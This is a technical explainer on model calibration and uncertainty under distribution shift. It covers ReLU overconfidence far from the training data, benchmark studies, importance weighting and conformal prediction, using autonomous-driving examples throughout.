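### Moving far from the training data

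Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero for a negative one. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, worked out what happens when an input $x$ is multiplied by a growing number $\alpha$:

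1. The input moves outwards along a straight line. Because the regions are convex and finite in number, it eventually enters one that it never leaves.
2. In that region, the margin between classes $k$ and $j$ is $\alpha\,(v_k-v_j)\cdot x + (a_k-a_j)$, where $v$ and $a$ are the slopes and constants of the two logits.
3. The class whose logit rises fastest along the line pulls ahead of all the others, and its margins grow without limit.

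If the constants are zero and the margin is 4, doubling the input within the region raises the margin to 8 and the confidence from 98.2% to 99.97%, even if nothing in the training data resembles the new input. The theorem states that for almost every $x$ and any $\varepsilon>0$, there is an $\alpha$ for which some class $k$ satisfies

$$\frac{e^{f_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_r e^{f_r(\alpha x)}} \ge 1-\varepsilon,$$

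where $f_r$ is the logit of class $r$. It requires only that no two classes have identical slopes within a region, which is almost always true of a trained network. Temperature scaling cannot prevent the effect. A temperature of 2 halves every margin, but an input about twice as far out restores it.

The theorem does not directly apply to photographs, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. Hein and colleagues multiplied the pixel values of random noise images until their networks reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and between 8 and 28 for three trained on colour images. When they clipped the results to the valid range, at least 98.7% of the images still had a confidence above 95%. But vehicle cameras do not record such images. Fog brings pixel values closer together, the opposite of this scaling, and a new city mostly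 rearranges familiar shapes. The theorem also does not cover transformers such as PETR and SegFormer, because their attention layers are not piecewise linear. The theorem shows that ordinary training does not ensure low confidence on unfamiliar inputs, but it does not show that confidence rises in fog.

In another of their tests, which is closer to driving, a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, had an average confidence of 95% on new photographs of those classes. On pictures of house numbers, where every answer was wrong, it still averaged 80%. Training the network to give low confidence on noise reduced this to 26%. On CIFAR-100, whose photographs look more like the training images, average confidence was still 76% after the same training. This training would probably help even less on foreign streets, which look more like the training streets than CIFAR-100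 looks like CIFAR-10.

### How calibration changes as the shift grows

The theorem does not predict how much calibration worsens under an ordinary shift. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, measured this for several kinds of classifier. They altered photographs in 16 ways at five strengths, and replaced random entries in data on online ad clicks. For the altered test sets, the table gives the median ECE in percent, then the upper quartile, which a quarter of the sets exceeded.

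| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Advertisement clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 / 28.8 | 10.2 / 16.4 | 9.7 / 13.5 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 / 18.0 | 7.2 / 12.9 | 11.3 / 14.9 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4 / 17.4 | 4.3 / 10.9 | 8.5 / 11.6 |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7 / 11.0 | 3.2 / 5.3 | 10.0 / 14.1 |

Confidence became less reliable as the shift grew with every method tested, and good calibration on unaltered data did not usually carry over to shifted data. Ensembles held up best overall, and five networks gave most of the benefit of a larger ensemble. The advertising data were a partial exception, since the ensemble's expected calibration error was no better than a single network's.

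Temperature scaling fitted on unaltered data still improved calibration on the photographs, though under strong shifts it helped less than an ensemble did. On the advertising data, it made calibration worse. Similarly, in the driving studies, corrections fitted on source data worked well in simulated fog but failed on a different collection of photographs.

### What large pre-trained models changed

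The 2019 results came from networks that started out overconfident or nearly calibrated. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that three newer image classifiers with extensive pretraining started out underconfident. ConvNeXt, for example, was right on 86.2% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, but its confidence was low enough to give an ECE of 9.4%. On ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of test photographs, the newer models' ECE was 2.2 to 3.7 percentage points lower than on the ordinary photographs, while older models' ECE was 1.6 to 5.1 points higher.

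The shift still raised confidence relative to accuracy, but in the newer models this partly cancelled their underconfidence. Suppose a model's confidence is 0.09 below its accuracy before a shift, and the shift raises confidence by 0.06 relative to accuracy. The gap shrinks to 0.03. If engineers first correct the model so that its gap before the shift is zero, and the shift has the same effect, the model ends up overconfident by 0.06, twice the error without correction. Hekler and colleagues found that correction made calibration worse for EVA, another of the newer models. Under the strongest image corruptions, its ECE was 3.4 points higher with temperature scaling than with no correction.

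Driving models do not necessarily start out underconfident. The ConvNeXt model that de Jorge and colleagues trained for segmentation was well calibrated on Cityscapes, so the ImageNet classifiers' underconfidence may come from their training rather than the network design. Hekler and colleagues also found that their ImageNet results did not carry over well to medical images.

In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with real shifts, such as a new hospital scanner or wildlife cameras in new locations. Models fine-tuned from foundation models were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch, before and after the shift. Ensembles of these fine-tuned models were the best calibrated, especially when each member was calibrated before averaging. Calibration methods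 designed for shift, such as density-aware calibration, did not reliably beat simpler ones.

For single models, adding a few unrelated images, in this case photographs of textures, to the data used to fit the correction helped most. This probably works by lowering confidence in general, and better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration on unshifted data.

Pretrained models can also be overconfident after a shift. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested foundation models for satellite images under simulated cloud. One had an ECE of 40.0% under heavy cloud, and 40.3% after temperature scaling fitted on clear images. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) reports that CLIP and SigLIP, which match images with text, are instead underconfident when engineers turn their raw similarity scores into class probabilities.

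### Two worlds with the same images

Without target labels, even a perfect calibration method cannot always determine whether a model's confidence is accurate. For example, a lidar detector in a new city might classify 1,000 distant upright shapes as pedestrians, each with a confidence of 0.9. It could be that 900 of them are pedestrians, or that only 600 are and the rest are bollards that return the same few lidar points. The scans and the detector's outputs would be identical in both cases, so the method could not determine whether the confidence should be 0.9 or 0.6.

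Any method that uses only this information must produce the same corrected confidence $c$ in both worlds. Its error is $|c-0.9|$ in one world and $|c-0.6|$ in the other, so the smallest error it can guarantee is 0.15, by choosing $c=0.75$. More unlabelled scans would not help, but labels for 100 randomly chosen shapes would usually distinguish the two worlds, because about 90 would be pedestrians in one and about 60 in the other, and chance would rarely move either count by more than ten.

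Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that, even with complete knowledge of the source data and the distribution of target inputs, an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy can be determined only if further assumptions fix how likely each label is for each input. Calibration compares confidence with accuracy, so the same limit applies. Pseudo-labels, density estimates and entropy minimisation cannot avoid this limit, because they all use the same unlabelled inputs.

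A sharp image of a car shows a car in any country, so for many objects it is implausible that the same image would need a different label elsewhere. But labelling rules can differ even for the same image. Waymo's boxes, for example, include side mirrors. In forecasting, the input doesn't contain the true answer. Two vehicles can approach a junction in the same way and then behave differently because local driving habits differ.

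*Conformal Calibration Transfer* (Doula, 2026) proves a related limit for methods that output a set of possible classes. If a method must include the true class 90% of the time under every possible labelling of the target data, in the worst case its sets contain on average at least 90% of the classes, which is nine of the ten in nuScenes.

### Different assumptions give different answers

An assumption about what stayed the same can rule out one of the worlds, but the result depends on which assumption we choose. Suppose half the upright shapes in the source data are people and half are poles. A detector gives a high score to 80% of the people and 20% of the poles, so 80% of the high-scoring shapes are people. In a new city, 62% of the shapes get a high score, up from 50%.

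Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the chance that a given input is a person does not, so the right confidence for a high-scoring shape is still 0.80. Under label shift, people and poles look the same as before but one has become more common. For 62% of shapes to score high, 70% must now be people, and the right confidence is 0.56/0.62, or about 0.90. The unlabelled data fit both explanations equally well. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (2023) derives an estimate for label shift, but it would mislead an engineer facing covariate shift.

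Garg and colleagues also proposed a practical way to estimate target accuracy. They set a confidence threshold so that the share of source examples above it equals the model's source accuracy. The share of target examples above the same threshold is then the estimated target accuracy. On a range of benchmarks, this was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. However, if precision falls from 0.9 to 0.7 in a new city but the distribution of confidences stays the same, the estimate does not fall. Penso calibrates a model directly to an estimate of its target accuracy, so any error in that estimate carries over to the confidences.

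### Importance weighting

Corrections fitted on source data can do harm on the target, as *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) also shows. Importance weighting tries to prevent this by making the labelled source data resemble the target. Each source example with input $x$ counts with weight

$$w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{target}}(x)}{p_{\text{source}}(x)}.$$

Suppose a detector gives every detection a confidence of 0.8. On its labelled source data, it makes 800 detections by day, of which 90% are right, and 200 at night, of which 40% are right. Overall precision is 0.8, so the detector is calibrated on that data. In the new city, half of the detections are at night.

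| | Source detections | Right | Weight | Weighted detections | Weighted right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 800 | 720 | 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 | 500 | 450 |
| Night | 200 | 80 | 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 | 500 | 200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 | | 1,000 | 650 |

The weighted precision is 0.65, so the engineer should lower the confidence from 0.8 to 0.65. To do this, the engineer needs only the share of detections made at night in the new city, not labels from it.

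The weighted estimate is right only if precision by day and precision at night both stay unchanged in the new city. If poor street lighting there lowers precision at night to 0.2, overall precision is 0.55, but the weighted estimate is still 0.65.

The source data must also contain every kind of input found in the target. Suppose 40% of the new city's detections are by day, 40% at night and 20% in snow, and the source has no snow. The weight for snow would be 0.2 divided by zero. Using only the day and night detections again gives an estimated precision of 0.65, but the true precision could be anything from 0.52, if every detection in snow is wrong, to 0.72, if every one is right.

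Weights can fail even when the source contains a few suitable examples. If only 10 of the 1,000 source detections are at night but 90% of the target detections are, each night detection gets a weight of 90. The effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, is a common measure of how much information remains after weighting. It is 640 in the table's example but only 12 here, because the result depends almost entirely on the ten night detections.

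Engineers rarely know the weights for whole images, but they can estimate them by training a classifier to distinguish source from target inputs. The weight is then $w=q/(1-q)$, where $q$ is the predicted probability that an input comes from the target. If the classifier separates the two cities with certainty, perhaps just from the camera's colours, $q$ reaches 1 for target images and their weight becomes infinite. Penso found that existing methods for calibrating without target labels often fail when the source and target differ greatly.

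### Conformal prediction with known weights

Conformal prediction produces a set or region that should contain the true answer with a chosen probability. For a forecaster and 90% coverage, one version works as follows:

1. Measure the final displacement error in 99 labelled scenes that the forecaster was not trained on.
2. Sort the errors and take the 90th smallest as the radius $r$.
3. Draw a circle of radius $r$ around the predicted end position in each new scene.

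If the new scenes come from the same distribution as the 99, at least 90% of the true positions will fall inside the circles on average, even if the forecaster is poor. This guarantee no longer holds after a shift. Similarly, when Taylor and colleagues kept a threshold chosen on clear days, missed objects exceeded their limit at night.

In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) restored the guarantee by weighting the errors with $w(x)$. Using noise measurements from aircraft wing sections, they tested intervals meant to contain 90% of the true values. Average coverage was 90.2% without a shift and 82.2% with one. Weighting raised it to 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated ones. Although these data had only five input variables, one method of estimating the weights sometimes produced infinite values, which the researchers had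 to limit.

*KMM-CP* (2026) restates the two conditions for the guarantee, a stable relation between inputs and labels and source data that cover the target. When the source barely covers the target, the method keeps its guarantee by giving circles too large to be useful. This happens because it assigns the new scene's weight to an infinitely large error. Suppose one of 100 calibration scenes is at night and 90% of the target scenes are. The calibration scenes have a total weight of 100 and a new night scene has a weight of 90, so 47% of the combined weight of 190 is assigned to an infinite error. A finite circle can hold at most the other 53%, so a circle that holds 90% must be infinite.

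Doula developed another way to get calibration data when a sensor changes. A vehicle carries the old and new sensors together and records unlabelled pairs of scans. Engineers train a network on these pairs to convert old scans into new ones, then use it to convert their labelled calibration data. Because the conversion is imperfect, the method compares the model's confidence on converted scans with its confidence on real scans from the new sensor, and requires higher coverage if they differ. For example, if the target error rate is 10% and the measured difference is 4%, it aims for an error rate of 6%. The guarantee assumes that the difference in confidence reflects most of the difference in errors, which engineers cannot check using unlabelled scans. Doula tested the method on corrupted photographs and satellite data, not on driving.

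Coverage is also an average over scenes. If a fifth of the scenes were at night, a forecaster's circles could contain 98% of true positions by day and 58% at night and still reach 90% overall.

### Adjusting after each outcome

Labels that arrive during use can replace assumptions about the shift. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, Gibbs and Candès (2021) adjust the size of the regions after every prediction. If $\alpha$ is the desired share of misses, the working level $\alpha_t$ changes by

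$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\text{err}_t),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the region missed the true answer and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.005$, a miss lowers the level by 0.0045, which enlarges the next region, and a hit raises it by 0.0005. The level stays steady when one region in ten misses.

The long-run share of misses approaches 10% no matter how the data change. With these settings, the share after $T$ predictions is guaranteed to be within $181/T$ of 10%. Guaranteeing a difference below one percentage point therefore takes more than 18,100 predictions, or about half an hour at ten forecasts a second. A larger $\gamma$ shortens this time but makes the regions fluctuate more.

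*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this a weaker guarantee than ordinary conformal coverage because it holds only on average over the whole stream. If all 8,000 forecasts on a motorway succeed and half of the 2,000 in a town fail, overall coverage is 90%, even though the vehicle was badly overconfident in the town.

This approach suits forecasting because the vehicle soon observes where each road user went. However, the outcome of a five-second forecast is not known for five seconds, so a vehicle that makes ten forecasts a second makes about 50 more before it can adjust. The vehicle also relies on its own tracking software to observe outcomes, and that software may lose track of road users behind other vehicles.

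A detector usually gets no such feedback, because it has no true labels to show whether a box really contained a pedestrian. Later scans can help, since a distant shape often becomes clearer as the vehicle approaches. But the detector's output on those scans is still only a prediction, and a pedestrian it misses in every scan provides no feedback at all.
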